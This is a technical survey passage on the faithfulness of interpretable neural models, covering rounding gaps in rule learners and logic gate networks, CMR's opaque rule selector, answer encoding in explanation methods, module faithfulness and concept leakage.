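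Gerlach proves that rounding can cause a large error even when every unit strongly prefers one function. For example, a network might have 1,000 units that can each output a constant 0 or a constant 1, and it might add up their outputs and divide by 10. The correct answer is 1. If every unit gives a weight of 0.99 to "0" and 0.01 to "1", each outputs 0.01, so the sum is 10 and the answer is exactly right. Rounding sets every unit to 0, so the answer becomes 0, although a discrete network with ten units set to 1 and the rest to 0 would give the correct answer. With 100,000 units, each could be 99.99 per cent confident and rounding would fail in the same way. Many tiny weights together determine the answer, much as many weak matches can in Neural LP.

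Gerlach therefore distinguishes the discretisation gap from the discrete optimality gap, which is the difference between the rounded network and the best discrete network of the same design. A model can lose nothing when rounded and still be far from the best discrete one.

In trained networks, too, a unit's confidence is a poor predictor of the damage from rounding it. Gerlach rounded single units while leaving the rest of the network soft, and compared the change in error with how evenly each unit had spread its weights. The rank correlation was between 0.02 and 0.45, depending on the layer and the design. An estimate based on the slope of the error predicted the change much better, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.99. However, the same estimate was not reliable for choosing a replacement for the top function. The ones chosen this way tended to change the unit's output a lot, and an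 estimate from the slope is least accurate for large changes.

### Rule learners before and after rounding

GLIDR, the rule learner of Johnson and colleagues, loses much more accuracy than the logic gate networks do. The soft model ranked the correct answer first in 93.2 per cent of questions about family relationships, compared with 68.4 per cent for the extracted rules. The share fell from 73.5 to 61.7 per cent on Aboriginal Australian kinship terms and from 87.8 to 71.2 per cent on medical terms. On these last two datasets, the extracted rules still beat the soft version of DRUM, which scored 46.0 and 66.0 per cent. But their scores varied more between runs. On family relationships, the standard deviation over ten runs rose from 0.67 to 4.75 points.

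One of GLIDR's rules suggests why no single extraction heuristic was best for all of them. In this rule, X is Y's niece if X is the niece of some Z, Y is X's aunt or uncle, and Y is Z's brother. The last condition requires Y to be male, so the rule can find uncles but not aunts. The model had split the weight in one position between "aunt" and "uncle". Keeping only "uncle" would not change what the rule derives, but keeping only "aunt" would produce a rule that never applies. In another rule, a similar split might mean that either relation will do, or that training has not yet singled one out. The weights do not distinguish these cases. Johnson and colleagues expect searching among possible roundings to work better than a fixed heuristic.

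*Logic of Hypotheses* (Bizzaro and Daniele, 2025) compares several rule learners before and after rounding. One of them, the Multi-Layer Logical Perceptron, alternates layers of soft AND and soft OR units based on products. Across 12 tabular datasets, its average F1 score was 0.87, while the rules extracted from it averaged 0.84. The largest drop was on chess endgames, from 0.83 to 0.74. The score did not change on five datasets, and it rose from 0.69 to 0.75 on records of a bank's marketing campaign, although the soft model's results there varied a lot between runs.

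The largest loss was in a game of noughts and crosses. Each square contained a picture of a handwritten digit, with 0 standing for X, 1 for O and 2 for an empty square. An image network turned each picture into three numbers, and a logical part used these to decide whether X had won. The only feedback in training was whether that decision was correct. Afterwards, Bizzaro and Daniele checked which digits each of the three outputs responded to, named the outputs accordingly, and evaluated the extracted formulas with those names.

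| Model | F1 before conversion to symbols | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Logic gate network | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| *Logic of Hypotheses*, OR of ANDs | 0.97 | 0.99 |

A model that always gives the most common answer scores 0.39, so the logic gate network was useless after conversion. In tests by Yousefi and colleagues, the same kind of network lost only 0.17 points out of 100 on handwritten digits. One likely reason for the difference is that their gates received 0s and 1s, while the gates here received intermediate numbers from the image network, which adds a computation gap.

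Besides rounding the rules, this comparison replaces the image network's imperfect readings with exact symbols. That replacement presumably explains why Bizzaro and Daniele's own model rises from 0.97 to 0.99, since they designed it so that rounding cannot change its answers. It may also explain part of the other model's fall. If an output named "X" also responds to some other digits, a formula that worked with the output may fail with the symbol.

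### Sharpening, noise and rounding during training

One remedy is to sharpen the choices gradually during training, as the event predictor RULES does. It divides the scores by the temperature before applying softmax, and slowly lowers the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the apple rules have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At 0.5 the weights become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 0.1 the top rule's weight is more than 0.99. Sharpening a finished model would have much the same effect as rounding it, but when the sharpening happens during training, the rest of the network can adapt to it.

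How quickly the temperature falls matters, because a very sharp softmax gives almost no training signal to low-weight options. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) tests this with a model that learns short programs over 100,000 training steps. When the temperature fell to its final value within 1,000 steps, the model's accuracy was 0 per cent. It was 41 per cent with 5,000 steps and 100 per cent with 10,000 or more.

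Another remedy is to add Gumbel noise, a type of random number, to each rule's score during training and use only the rule with the highest total. Each rule is then chosen with a probability equal to its original weight. With the apple weights, training would use "red and round" in 60 per cent of cases and the other two rules in 30 and 10 per cent. A network that needs all three rules at once gets inconsistent results, so training favours settings that work with a single rule.

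Yousefi and colleagues support this with an approximate formula:

average error with noise ≈ error without noise + (π² / 12T²) × curvature

Here T is the temperature, and the curvature measures how sharply the error bends as the scores change. Minimising the left side favours flat regions, where changing the scores has little effect on the error, and rounding is a large change to the scores. The terms the formula omits shrink only when T is large, so it explains less about the low temperatures that were also tested.

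Noise alone does not guarantee a small gap. If the weights stayed at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, rounding would still discard two rules that training had used in a combined 40 per cent of cases. The method worked for Yousefi and colleagues because almost every unit also settled on a single function. They found that noise helped even with soft choices, and that adding hard choices reduced the gap further but slowed learning.

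Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact Boolean Networks*, object that the noise does not resemble the errors that rounding causes. They instead round the network one layer at a time. Once the first layer's weights stabilise, they freeze its top functions and continue training the later layers, which learn to work with 0s and 1s. On CIFAR-10, this gave higher accuracy than Gumbel noise at every noise setting they tried. Rounding more layers during training narrowed the gap between the soft and rounded networks, but rounding all of them did not give the highest accuracy, probably because it left the network too little freedom to keep learning.

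Gerlach compared several schedules for rounding during training. The table shows the rounded networks' final accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two sizes of one design and the small version of another.

| Network | Rounding after training | All units at one point during training | Units one by one, using the slope estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact, small | 64.6% | 66.4% | 66.3% |
| Compact, medium | 67.7% | 69.3% | 69.3% |
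| TreeLogicNet, small | 59.3% | 60.5% | 60.8% |

Rounding during training improved accuracy by 1.2 to 1.8 points, but the elaborate schedule did little better than switching all the units at once. Gerlach takes this as a sign that giving the network time to adapt to discrete computation is an important source of the improvement.

### Hard choices in the forward pass

A network can also compute with the rounded rule from the start and use the mixture only to calculate slopes. Researchers call this the straight-through estimator. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) writes the output as

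output = soft + constant(hard − soft)

where "constant" tells the training program to ignore the bracket when it calculates slopes. In the apple example, the mixture gives 0.4 and the top rule gives 0. The output is 0.4 + (0 − 0.4) = 0, exactly the top rule's answer. The slopes are still those of the mixture, negative for the red rule's score and positive for the other two. If the photograph shows an apple, training will therefore lower the red rule's score and raise the other two, although neither of them affected the output.

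The network already uses only its top choices during training, so rounding it afterwards changes nothing and there is no discretisation gap. This holds when the network picks the highest score without noise. If Gumbel noise is added to the scores, the network may use a different option in training from the one it keeps at the end.

If the network computes its output with the rounded rules but trains on the gradients of the soft mixture, a training step may go in the wrong direction, because the gradients belong to a different function. Dropping the soft gradients doesn't solve this, because the options that weren't chosen then get no training signal, as Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues show. They use a softened version of the choice in training to avoid this.

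Hard choices can also make a network settle on the wrong operations too early. In *Differentiable Logic Synthesis* (2026), this happened to a network with hard choices and Gumbel noise, which never got past 88.5 per cent accuracy, while gradually sharpened soft selection reached 100 per cent. The paper calls this shortfall a discretisation gap, but in Gerlach's terms it is a discrete optimality gap, because it comes from poor rule choices in training rather than from rounding.

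Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, found a similar trade-off in networks that become logical formulas when all their weights are −1, 0 or 1. No method for reaching those weights was best everywhere. The straight-through method reached whole-number weights in every run on six datasets and had the best overall accuracy. An older method reached them less reliably, but on some structured problems it found exact formulas in fewer than ten steps. A third method, which penalises weights for being far from whole numbers, reached them consistently but failed on datasets with many relevant features.

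### Equal accuracy and equal answers

The other remedies still leave two models to compare, and equal accuracy does not show that they agree. If a soft network and its rounded version each classify 90 out of 100 photographs correctly, they may make the same ten mistakes or ten different ones. If they misclassify different photographs, they disagree on 20, and on those 20 the rounded rule explains an answer that the network did not give.

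Accuracy alone does not show how often the soft and rounded networks give the same answer. On CIFAR-10, the soft network scored 52.04 per cent and the rounded one 50.72 per cent, so they could disagree on anywhere from about 1 to 97 per cent of the photographs. Both scored 100 per cent on the training photographs, so they gave the same answers there, but this agreement did not fully carry over to new photographs. A researcher who wants to use the rounded rules as an explanation should therefore report how often the two networks give the same answer, as well as how often each is right.

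For some networks, a proof can replace this count. *Logic of Hypotheses* uses the Gödel versions of AND and OR, which take the smallest and the largest value. The smallest of several numbers is above 0.5 exactly when all of them are, and the largest is above 0.5 exactly when at least one of them is. Negation subtracts a number from 1, which moves it to the other side of 0.5. Rounding all the numbers at the start therefore gives the same answer as rounding only the result at the end. Bizzaro and Daniele use this to guarantee that the soft model and the extracted formula give the same yes-or-no answer on every input. The guarantee fails with products. In their counterexample, a rule with a weight of 0.6 holds to degree 0.7. The product is 0.42, which rounds to 0, or "no", but both numbers round to 1, so the extracted rule gives "yes".

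The weights also need a special form, because a softmax may give every option less than 0.5. For each choice, Bizzaro and Daniele subtract the average of the two highest scores from all the scores and apply the logistic function. The scores 1.79, 1.10 and 0 become weights of 0.59, 0.41 and 0.19. These do not sum to 1, so this is not strictly soft selection, but exactly one weight is always above 0.5. For the green apple, the red rule gives min(0.59, 0) = 0, the green rule gives min(0.41, 1) = 0.41, and the stem rule gives min(0.19, 1) = 0.19. The largest of these is 0.41, which is below 0.5, so the answer is "no", the same as that of the top rule alone. The two answers always match, because only the top rule has a weight above 0.5.

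That restriction may reduce accuracy somewhat. On the 12 tabular datasets, the model averaged 0.85, compared with 0.87 for the soft perceptron and 0.89 for an ordinary neural network. On the two datasets with the most classes, even the rounded perceptron beat the model.

The Deep Concept Reasoner has the same property in its experiments, which also use the Gödel operations. Rounding its truth degrees, roles and relevances at 0.5 cannot change whether its output for a class is above 0.5. CMR multiplies truth degrees and mixes whole rules, so its top rule alone is not guaranteed to give an output on the same side of 0.5 as the mixture.

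## Does the rule decide the prediction, or the network that picks the rule?

If CMR's selector puts nearly all the weight on one rule, rounding the rule weights hardly changes the output. The prediction then comes from a single readable rule, which the network executes exactly. However, the selector receives the whole photograph, and its choice of rule may already have determined the prediction.

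### Three rules that can give any answer

Debot and colleagues prove that CMR is a universal binary classifier, meaning it can match any neural network that makes yes-or-no predictions, whatever concepts CMR uses. They state the theorem for rulebooks with more than three rules, but the proof uses only three. One has no conditions and is therefore always true, one requires every concept to be present, and one requires every concept to be absent.

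The selector can answer "yes" by picking the rule that is always true, and "no" by picking a rule that fails. If any concept has a truth degree below 0.5, the rule that requires every concept to be present fails. Otherwise, the rule that requires every concept to be absent fails. For every input, the rulebook therefore contains a rule that gives the desired answer, and a large enough selector can learn to pick it.

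The proof is easiest to follow with a concept unrelated to the task. Suppose every photograph shows an apple or a pear next to a tossed coin. The task is to recognise the apples, and the network's only concept is "heads". A network that received only this concept would be right half the time, but CMR can be right every time.

| Photograph | Rule that the selector picks | Value of the rule | Output |
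|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, heads | Always an apple | 1 | Apple |
| Apple, tails | Always an apple | 1 | Apple |
| Pear, heads | Apple if tails | 0 | Not an apple |
| Pear, tails | Apple if heads | 0 | Not an apple |

The network executes the rule that comes with each output. But only the selector distinguishes apples from pears, and the rulebook doesn't show how it does so.

With a single concept, the selector can work without the rule that is always true. It can choose "apple if heads" for an apple next to heads and "apple if tails" for an apple next to tails. Each apple then gets a rule whose condition is visibly met. This looks more like a reason, but it explains the prediction no better. The rule is still a cause of the output, as the builders say, because switching the coin's predicted side would change the answer. But it doesn't explain why the network calls one fruit an apple and the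 other not.

Debot and colleagues acknowledge that if CMR learns the three rules from the proof, the selector "simply becomes a proxy for y", where y is the answer. They still count the theorem among CMR's strengths, because it means that a poor set of concepts need not make the model less accurate. Both points hold because information missing from the concepts can reach the answer through the selector.

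### What passed through the selector

The theorem shows what a selector could do, and experiments in which Debot and colleagues removed concepts show what trained selectors did.

In one of them, CMR had to add two handwritten digits without any concepts for 0 and 1. The table compares its accuracy with that of strict bottleneck models, which predict the sum from the concepts alone.

| Model | Concepts for all ten digits | No concepts for 0 and 1 |
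|---|---|---|
| Strict bottleneck, decision tree | 96.73% | 77.63% |
| Strict bottleneck, boosted trees | 96.73% | 76.54% |
| Strict bottleneck, neural network | 97.41% | 72.51% |
| CMR | 97.25% | 94.65% |

The best strict model lost 19 points, while CMR lost less than 3. We can estimate the highest accuracy any strict model could reach by assuming that all digits are equally common. In 64 per cent of pairs, both digits have a concept, so the sum is certain. In 32 per cent, exactly one digit is a 0 or a 1, and the model has to guess between the two values, so it gets half of these pairs right. In the remaining 4 per cent, both digits are a 0 or a 1, and the best guess is a sum of 1, which is also right half the time. The estimated maximum accuracy is therefore 64 + 16 + 2 = 82 per cent.

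CMR's accuracy was more than 12 points above this limit. The experiments rounded every concept to 0 or 1 before evaluating the rules, so the concepts could not pass on extra information through their exact truth degrees. They could still do so through mistakes, for example if the network predicted a 6 for every 0. But the concepts were 99.73 per cent accurate, so with 16 concepts per pair, at most about 4 per cent of pairs could contain a mistake. At least 8 points of CMR's accuracy must therefore have come through the selector. This is an inference from the published figures, and Debot and colleagues did not measure it.

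The learned rules show how this happened. CMR has a separate rulebook for each possible sum. The rulebooks for sums of 3 and 4 both contain a rule that requires a 3 and no other recognised digit. If the images show a 3 and a 1, the concepts include only the 3, so this rule holds in both rulebooks. To get the right answer, the selector has to pick it for the sum of 4 and pick a rule that doesn't hold for the sum of 3. If the other digit is a 0, the selector has to do the opposite. The concepts are identical in the two cases, so only the selector can distinguish the 0 from the 1.

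Debot and colleagues also removed concepts from a model that classifies photographs of celebrities. The model must decide whether the person has black hair, whether the hair is wavy and whether the person is male, and a prediction counts as correct only if all three answers are right. With 37 concepts, CMR was right for 63.17 per cent of the photographs, compared with 50.39 per cent for the best strict model and 65.33 per cent for an ordinary neural network. With fewer concepts, the strict models became much less accurate, while CMR's accuracy stayed high.

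At the end of this series, CMR had one concept left, "five o'clock shadow". The three questions have eight possible combinations of answers, and a model that receives a single yes-or-no concept can give only two of them. CMR's rulebook for black hair consisted of these rules:

- The person has black hair.
- The person has black hair if there is a five o'clock shadow.
- The person has black hair if there is no five o'clock shadow.

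The rulebooks for wavy hair and for being male had the same form. These are the rules from the proof, so training does find this solution when the concepts are poor enough. Debot and colleagues agree that the rules are not meaningful, and consider them a natural result of having only one concept.

In a third experiment, Debot and colleagues gave CMR a fixed set of rules taken from a decision tree that classifies restaurant reviews. CMR was still more accurate than the tree, which they attribute to the selector. The tree answers "yes" if any of its rules for "yes" holds, while CMR does so only if the selected rule holds. If both models work from the same concepts, the selector can therefore change a "yes" from the tree to a "no", but never the reverse. The extra accuracy would then come entirely from cases in which the selector chose a rule that did not hold when another rule did.

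### Rules that the selector picks because they fail

Some of CMR's learned rules can never hold. With 12 concepts for the celebrity photographs, each of the three rulebooks contains a rule requiring all 12, including both "bald" and "blond hair". For the restaurant reviews, several rules require the food to be good, bad and not mentioned, all in the same review. When the selector picks one of these rules, the answer is "no" whatever the concepts are.

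The full rulebook for the reviews has 12 rules, 7 for "negative" and 5 for "positive". Two have no conditions, so they are always true, and four can never be true. For these six rules, half of the rulebook, the choice of rule fixes the answer. This count doesn't show how often the selector uses them, which would matter more.

The other six rules use real features of a review, but they do not always separate good reviews from bad ones. One rule classifies a review as positive if the food is bad, the service is not good and the review does not mention noise. A rule for "negative" has the same conditions and adds that the ambience is not bad. Every review that satisfies the rule for "negative" therefore also satisfies the rule for "positive". For such a review, someone who knows all the concepts and both rules still cannot predict the answer without running the selector.

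Other rules make sense only as a way of answering "no". In the digit task without concepts for 0 and 1, one rule gives a sum of 0 if the digits are 3 and 5. Debot and colleagues explain that CMR needs a rule that fails in order to reject a sum of 0, so it learns arbitrary ones. The selector can safely use this rule for two 2s, because they aren't 3 and 5 and the rule fails. Reading the rulebook as a list of what the network has learned about arithmetic would therefore be badly misleading.

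An ordinary list of rules gives a "no" only if every rule fails, whereas CMR gives a "no" if the selected rule fails, even if another rule in the rulebook holds. Explaining a "no" from CMR would therefore require explaining why the selector did not pick a rule that holds. Debot and colleagues list this as a limitation, noting that CMR focuses on explaining positive answers.

### How far the prototype term helps

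Debot and colleagues' main safeguard is the prototype term, which favours rules that resemble the examples they are used for. Without it, a rule that omits a concept can be as accurate as one that includes it, so nothing would stop CMR from learning empty rules. The term does not help with the coin. The always-true rule scores only 0.5 for each apple, because the coin is irrelevant in that rule. "Apple if heads" scores 1 for an apple next to heads, and "apple if tails" scores 1 for an apple next to tails. The prototype term therefore pushes the network away from the empty rule and towards the two rules that include the coin, which makes the explanation more plausible but no more faithful.

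This is harder with many concepts, because twenty concepts have about a million possible combinations and a small rulebook cannot contain a matching rule for each one. Each rule has to cover many different apples, so the term favours keeping only the concepts that those apples share. The reader learns something true about those apples, but some pears may have the same concepts, and the selector picks another rule for those pears.

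The term cannot prevent that, because it applies only to positive examples. Debot and colleagues had little choice but to limit it this way. If the selector picked a rule that matches the concepts of a pear, the rule would hold and the network would classify the pear as an apple. The selector therefore has to be free to pick a rule that does not match a negative example, and the coin network uses this freedom.

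Debot and colleagues warn that if the term dominates training, CMR may learn rules that can only be used to answer "yes". They balance the term with an adjustable weight on accuracy, which they set to 0.1 for the digits, 4 for the restaurant reviews and 30 for the celebrity photographs. Accuracy therefore counted most on the photographs, where the concepts leave out much of what the task requires.

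### What formal verification guarantees

Formal verification gives the builders a better reply, which does not depend on understanding the selector. Suppose the rulebook for "apple" contains two rules, "red" and "red and not square". Whichever one the selector picks, the output can be "apple" only if the object is red. A computer can check such properties by treating the selector's choice as unknown and going through every possibility. The guarantee also covers a mixture of rules, since a weighted average cannot be higher than the highest value in it.

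Debot and colleagues verified in this way that CMR, when it adds digits, never relies on two different digits for the same image. For the celebrity photographs with 12 concepts, they verified that the model never predicts wavy hair for a bald person. Every rule for wavy hair requires the person not to be bald, except one that requires all 12 concepts at once. The guarantee about wavy hair therefore assumes that the network never predicts that someone is both bald and blond. It also applies only to the concepts the network predicts, which may not match the person in the photograph.

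How much verification can guarantee depends on the rulebook. If the rules for "apple" include one that is always true, the selector might pick it even for a blue square, so no set of concepts guarantees a "no". If they include one that can never be true, the selector might pick it even for a perfect apple, so no set of concepts guarantees a "yes". The rulebooks for restaurant reviews contain both kinds of rule for both answers, so they allow either answer whatever the concepts of a review are.

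This makes verification a useful test of the rulebook. A proved property limits what the selector can do, however opaque the selector is. The coin network has no such property to prove, so the selector alone may determine its predictions. But even a good guarantee explains only part of a network's behavior. For example, knowing that everything the network classifies as an apple must be red does not explain why it accepts some red objects and rejects others.

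### Answers encoded in selections

The same problem affects a wider class of explanation methods, in which one network, the selector, picks the parts of an input that matter and a second, the predictor, receives only those parts. For a photograph of a digit, the selector might pick 20 pixels and hide the rest. If the predictor still recognises the digit, those pixels seem to be the reason. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that this conclusion can be wrong when the two networks are trained together.

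One such method, L2X, recognised handwritten digits with 96.0 per cent accuracy from a single pixel. No single pixel contains enough information for that accuracy. The selector had identified the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position, for example by picking one position for every 3 and another for every 8, and the predictor had learned to decode it.

Jethani and colleagues prove that training rewards such codes. If the input determines the answer, there are at least as many features as classes, and the training objective penalises each feature that the selector shows, then the best solution shows at most one feature per input. A digit image has 784 pixels and there are only ten digits, so there are more than enough pixels for the selector to use a different one to signal each digit.

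To detect the codes, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate network on images with randomly chosen pixels visible. A random choice of pixels encodes nothing, so this network could learn only from the pixels' values. They then gave it the pixels each method selected. Their own method, REAL-X, also trains its predictor on random selections.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with the separate network |
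|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

For L2X, the separate network did about as well as guessing among ten digits. However, *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a way to fool this check on film reviews. It built each explanation from ten words typical of the label the classifier had predicted, without examining the classifier in any other way. These explanations reached 83.7 per cent accuracy in the check, enough to pass. The words do point to the predicted label, but they were picked after the prediction was known. A selector can pick a sensible-looking rule in the same way.

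Jethani and colleagues also prove that jointly trained selectors can leave out the feature that determines which other features matter. In their example of patients with chest pain, a blood test for troponin, which indicates heart damage, determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts the patient's risk of dying. The selector can read the troponin value and then pass only the scan or only the X-ray to the predictor, so troponin affects every prediction but appears in none of the explanations. A rule selector can do the same by using one rule for patients with high troponin and another for the rest, neither of which mentions troponin.

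Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, extend the result to what they call switch features, which affect the answer only through the range they fall in, such as whether the temperature is above or below 20 degrees. In their example, a café's profit depends on hot drinks in cold weather and on iced drinks in warm weather. The selector can hide the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor can learn that a missing temperature means warm weather. The prediction stays the same and the explanation is shorter, so hiding the temperature scores better on the training objective.

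Ellinson and colleagues prove that this works for any number of classes and for numerical answers. They also prove that a selector can leave the feature out of its explanations at least as often as the feature's value falls in its most common range. If 70 per cent of days are warm, temperature can be missing from 70 per cent of the explanations without any loss of accuracy. They did not prove that training will find this solution, so they tested it on artificial data in which a switch feature was equally likely to be in either of two ranges. INVASE listed the feature as important for about 51 per cent of inputs and L2X for about 58 per cent, although it mattered for all of them. Both figures are close to the 50 per cent that the proof shows is possible.

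To remedy this, they replace hidden values with random values from the data instead of a fixed value such as 0, so that the predictor cannot easily detect which values are missing. With this change, the switch feature appeared in 100 per cent of explanations in the median run, as it did for REAL-X.

These remedies only partly carry over to rules. They prevent the predictor from learning to decode the selection, but CMR's predictor doesn't need to learn this, because executing a rule already turns the selector's choice into a "yes" or a "no". The selector changed the answers even with the fixed rules from the decision tree, which were not trained together with it. Jethani and colleagues expect the same difficulty wherever a network produces a readable linear model for each input, since its numbers can encode the answer.

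Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) define encoding in general terms in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. An explanation is encoding if its selection of which values to show helps predict the answer beyond what those values themselves predict. The paper identifies this extra predictive power through conditional dependence. Applied to CMR, the test would be whether the choice of rule still helps to predict the answer once all the concepts are known, and it clearly does for a 3 next to an unrecognised 0 or 1.

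### Running the network without its selector

Later models have kept opaque selectors. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* presents the hierarchical successor to CMR, in which the selector receives an embedding as well as the concepts that the rule may mention. Information can therefore bypass the concepts at every level of the hierarchy. *Locally Interpretable Individualized Treatment Rules for Black-Box Decision Models* (2026) uses a gating network to assign each patient to one of several readable models, whose parameters supply the treatment rule. The network must choose a single model instead of a blend, which makes the rule easier to read but does not explain why a patient was assigned to that model.

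In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025), two of CMR's creators, propose a way to measure the problem. They classify CMR's selector as a sidechannel, meaning a path by which information reaches the answer without passing through the concepts. They also count the Deep Concept Reasoner's rules as a sidechannel, because a neural network writes a new rule for each input. Suppose five concepts are all true and the reasoner uses a rule that requires all five. A rule that required only two of them, or none, would have given the same answer, and nobody can see why the network wrote the five-concept rule.

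Debot and Marra run each model twice, once normally and once with a sidechannel that does not depend on the input. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the two runs give the same answer. For CMR, one way to switch off the selector is to apply every rule at once and answer "yes" if any holds. In the coin network, some rule always holds, so the answer is always "apple". If half the photographs show apples, the score is 50 per cent.

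The score can mislead when one answer is rare. If only one photograph in 20 showed an apple and the network without its selector always answered "no", the score would be 95 per cent, although the selector was responsible for every "yes". Debot and Marra use a stricter version for the digit task, where each sum is rare. The sample size also limits the score's precision. By their formula, 1,000 test examples estimate the score to within about 4.3 points with 95 per cent confidence, not the 2 points in their worked example.

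Models trained only for accuracy had low scores. Some relied on their sidechannel even when the concepts contained enough information for the prediction. Debot and Marra added a penalty for disagreement between the two runs, which raised the scores and let them choose how much accuracy to give up. In one case, the penalty lowered a linear model's accuracy at predicting whether a celebrity was young only slightly, from 84.94 to 84.75 per cent. It also shifted the model's largest weights from numbers with no clear meaning to concepts such as "grey hair".

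On the digit task, CMR could be accurate or independent of its selector, but not both, even though its rules can in principle express addition. Debot and Marra traced this to how CMR learns rules. When they supplied rules from a decision tree and let CMR learn three more, it became almost perfect on both measures.

They had turned off the prototype term in these experiments, so the low scores do not show that the term fails. The original results for digit addition suggest that it can work. With the term switched on and concepts for all ten digits, CMR found the correct rules. Each rule requires its own two digits and excludes all the others, so applying all the rules at once should give the same answers as letting the selector choose one. Unlike the rules for five o'clock shadows, the rules in that network fully describe the task, and the selector only has to find the one that fits.

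## Do named conditions and operations do what their names say?

Even when a network reaches its answer through a rule such as "if red and round, then apple", the rule explains the prediction only if the number labelled "red" depends on redness and the operation labelled "and" computes a conjunction. In CMR, AND is a fixed multiplication, so only the conditions might not match their names. Other systems learn their operations, and nothing guarantees that a learned operation matches its name. Marra and colleagues give the example of a network that receives 0.7 and 0.2 as the probabilities of two independent events. The probability of both is 0.14, but an ordinary network can learn to output something else, even if its designers restrict the output to between 0 and 1.

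### Modules called "find" and "filter"

A neural module network answers a question by running a short program whose steps are small neural networks, called modules. People read this program much as they would read a rule, although the network doesn't choose softly among rules. To check the sentence "All the dogs are black" against a picture, the program finds the dogs and counts them, filters them for black ones and counts those, then compares the two numbers. Training usually rewards only the final answer, so it doesn't require the "find" module to locate the dogs.

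Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, checked what the modules do. Their network judged whether a sentence was true of two photographs. For 536 examples, experts drew boxes around the objects that each module should return. A module got credit for an object if it gave a probability above 0.5 to a box that largely overlapped the expert's box. An object detector supplied the modules' boxes and missed some objects, so the highest possible F1 score was 0.89.

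| Version of the network | Correct answers | Faithfulness of the modules (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counting module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counting by adding up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Counting with a correction for overlaps | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with each word encoded separately | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same, with pretrained modules instead | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

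The version with the most correct answers had the least faithful modules. Its counting module receives the visual features of the boxes as well as their probabilities, so it can do the finding and filtering itself. In one example, it counted three objects correctly although "find" had given most of the boxes meaningless probabilities. A module that only adds up probabilities cannot make up for bad ones, so the earlier modules have to supply accurate probabilities. But such a module counts twenty boxes at 5 per cent each as one object, and counts an object twice if two boxes cover it. The third version learns to correct for these errors without receiving the visual features.

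The word encoding caused another problem because, as in the dispute over attention, a word's vector can contain information about its neighbours. The vector for "car" in "red car" may already represent a red car, leaving nothing for "filter" to do. In one case, "find llamas" returned no llamas, presumably because the sentence was about llamas eating and those in the picture were not eating. Hiding the other words from the module solved this. Subramanian and colleagues pretrained "find" and "filter" on a different dataset with labelled boxes.

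Even with both changes, the score was only about half of the maximum possible, 0.89. It varied between objects, from 0.71 for finding dogs to 0.05 for finding safety pins, so a module's name can be fairly accurate for common objects and almost meaningless for rare ones.

Supervision did not reduce performance in a second network, which answered questions about written passages. Subramanian and colleagues scored its modules on the probability they gave to the correct words, with lower scores meaning higher probability. Training some modules on automatically generated answers improved the score from 11.2 to 6.5, and the network's performance rose from 65.3 to 65.7. What a module does also depends on which other modules are available. Without a module for picking the largest number, "find touchdowns" has to find the longest touchdown by itself. Removing the modules for sorting and comparing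 gave a score of 8.4.

More faithful modules did not always make networks better at new kinds of question. In the text network, supervising the modules raised performance from 32.3 to 78.3 when the training questions asked for maximums and the test questions asked for minimums. In the image network, the version with the least faithful modules tended to generalise best, so good performance on new questions does not show that the modules are faithful.

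### Rules that are neural networks

The word "rule" can be misleading. In *Neural Production Systems*, Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues (2021) describe a network that predicts how objects move and interact. They named it after production systems, AI programs from the 1980s that apply if-then rules to a list of facts. The network chooses a single rule for each object using Gumbel noise. Each rule consists of a learned list of numbers, which determines when it applies, and a small neural network, which changes the object. Neither part contains a readable condition or conclusion, so people who see that the network picked rule 3 know which small network ran but not what it computed.

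Researchers can still observe what each rule is used for. In one task, a network with four rules had to shift or rotate images of digits in four ways. It used a different rule for each operation in all 20,000 cases, though it received the operation's name as an input. In another task, the network had to infer which of four additions and subtractions to apply to a pair of coordinates. With four rules, it again learned to use a different one for each operation.

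The division was less tidy with five rules. Rule 3 handled 453 of the 494 subtractions of y-coordinates, but 60 of its 513 uses were additions. The network split the additions of y-coordinates among four rules (335, 99, 57 and 15). Didolkar and colleagues correctly note that it mostly used four of the five rules. But "subtract y" describes only what rule 3 usually does, and people seldom know how many operations a task contains. The results show a division of labour among small networks rather than a set of readable rules. *On Conditional and Compositional Language Model Differentiable Prompting* (2023) uses "rule" even more loosely, for the heads of an attention mechanism.

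### Extra information in a truth degree

Suppose a network has fixed operations and one readable rule for apples, "red and round". Every photograph shows a red, round fruit, but half show apples and half show tomatoes.

| Photograph | "Red" | "Round" | Product | Answer at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | Apple |
| Tomato | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | Not an apple |

All the truth degrees are above 0.5, so the concepts are 100 per cent accurate by the usual test. The answers are also always right. But the rule as people read it applies equally to apples and tomatoes. The network separates them by giving "red" a lower truth degree for tomatoes, even though they are as red as the apples. Training can produce this result because the lower truth degree slightly worsens the score for "red" but greatly improves the score for "apple".

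This is leakage, where a named part passes information to the prediction that its name does not describe. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) formally defines task leakage as occurring when the network's numbers for a concept contain more information about the answer than the true concept does. In the example, true redness provides 0 bits of information about whether the fruit is an apple, because everything is red, while the truth degree provides 1 bit, which is enough to determine the answer. A concept's numbers can also leak information about another concept.

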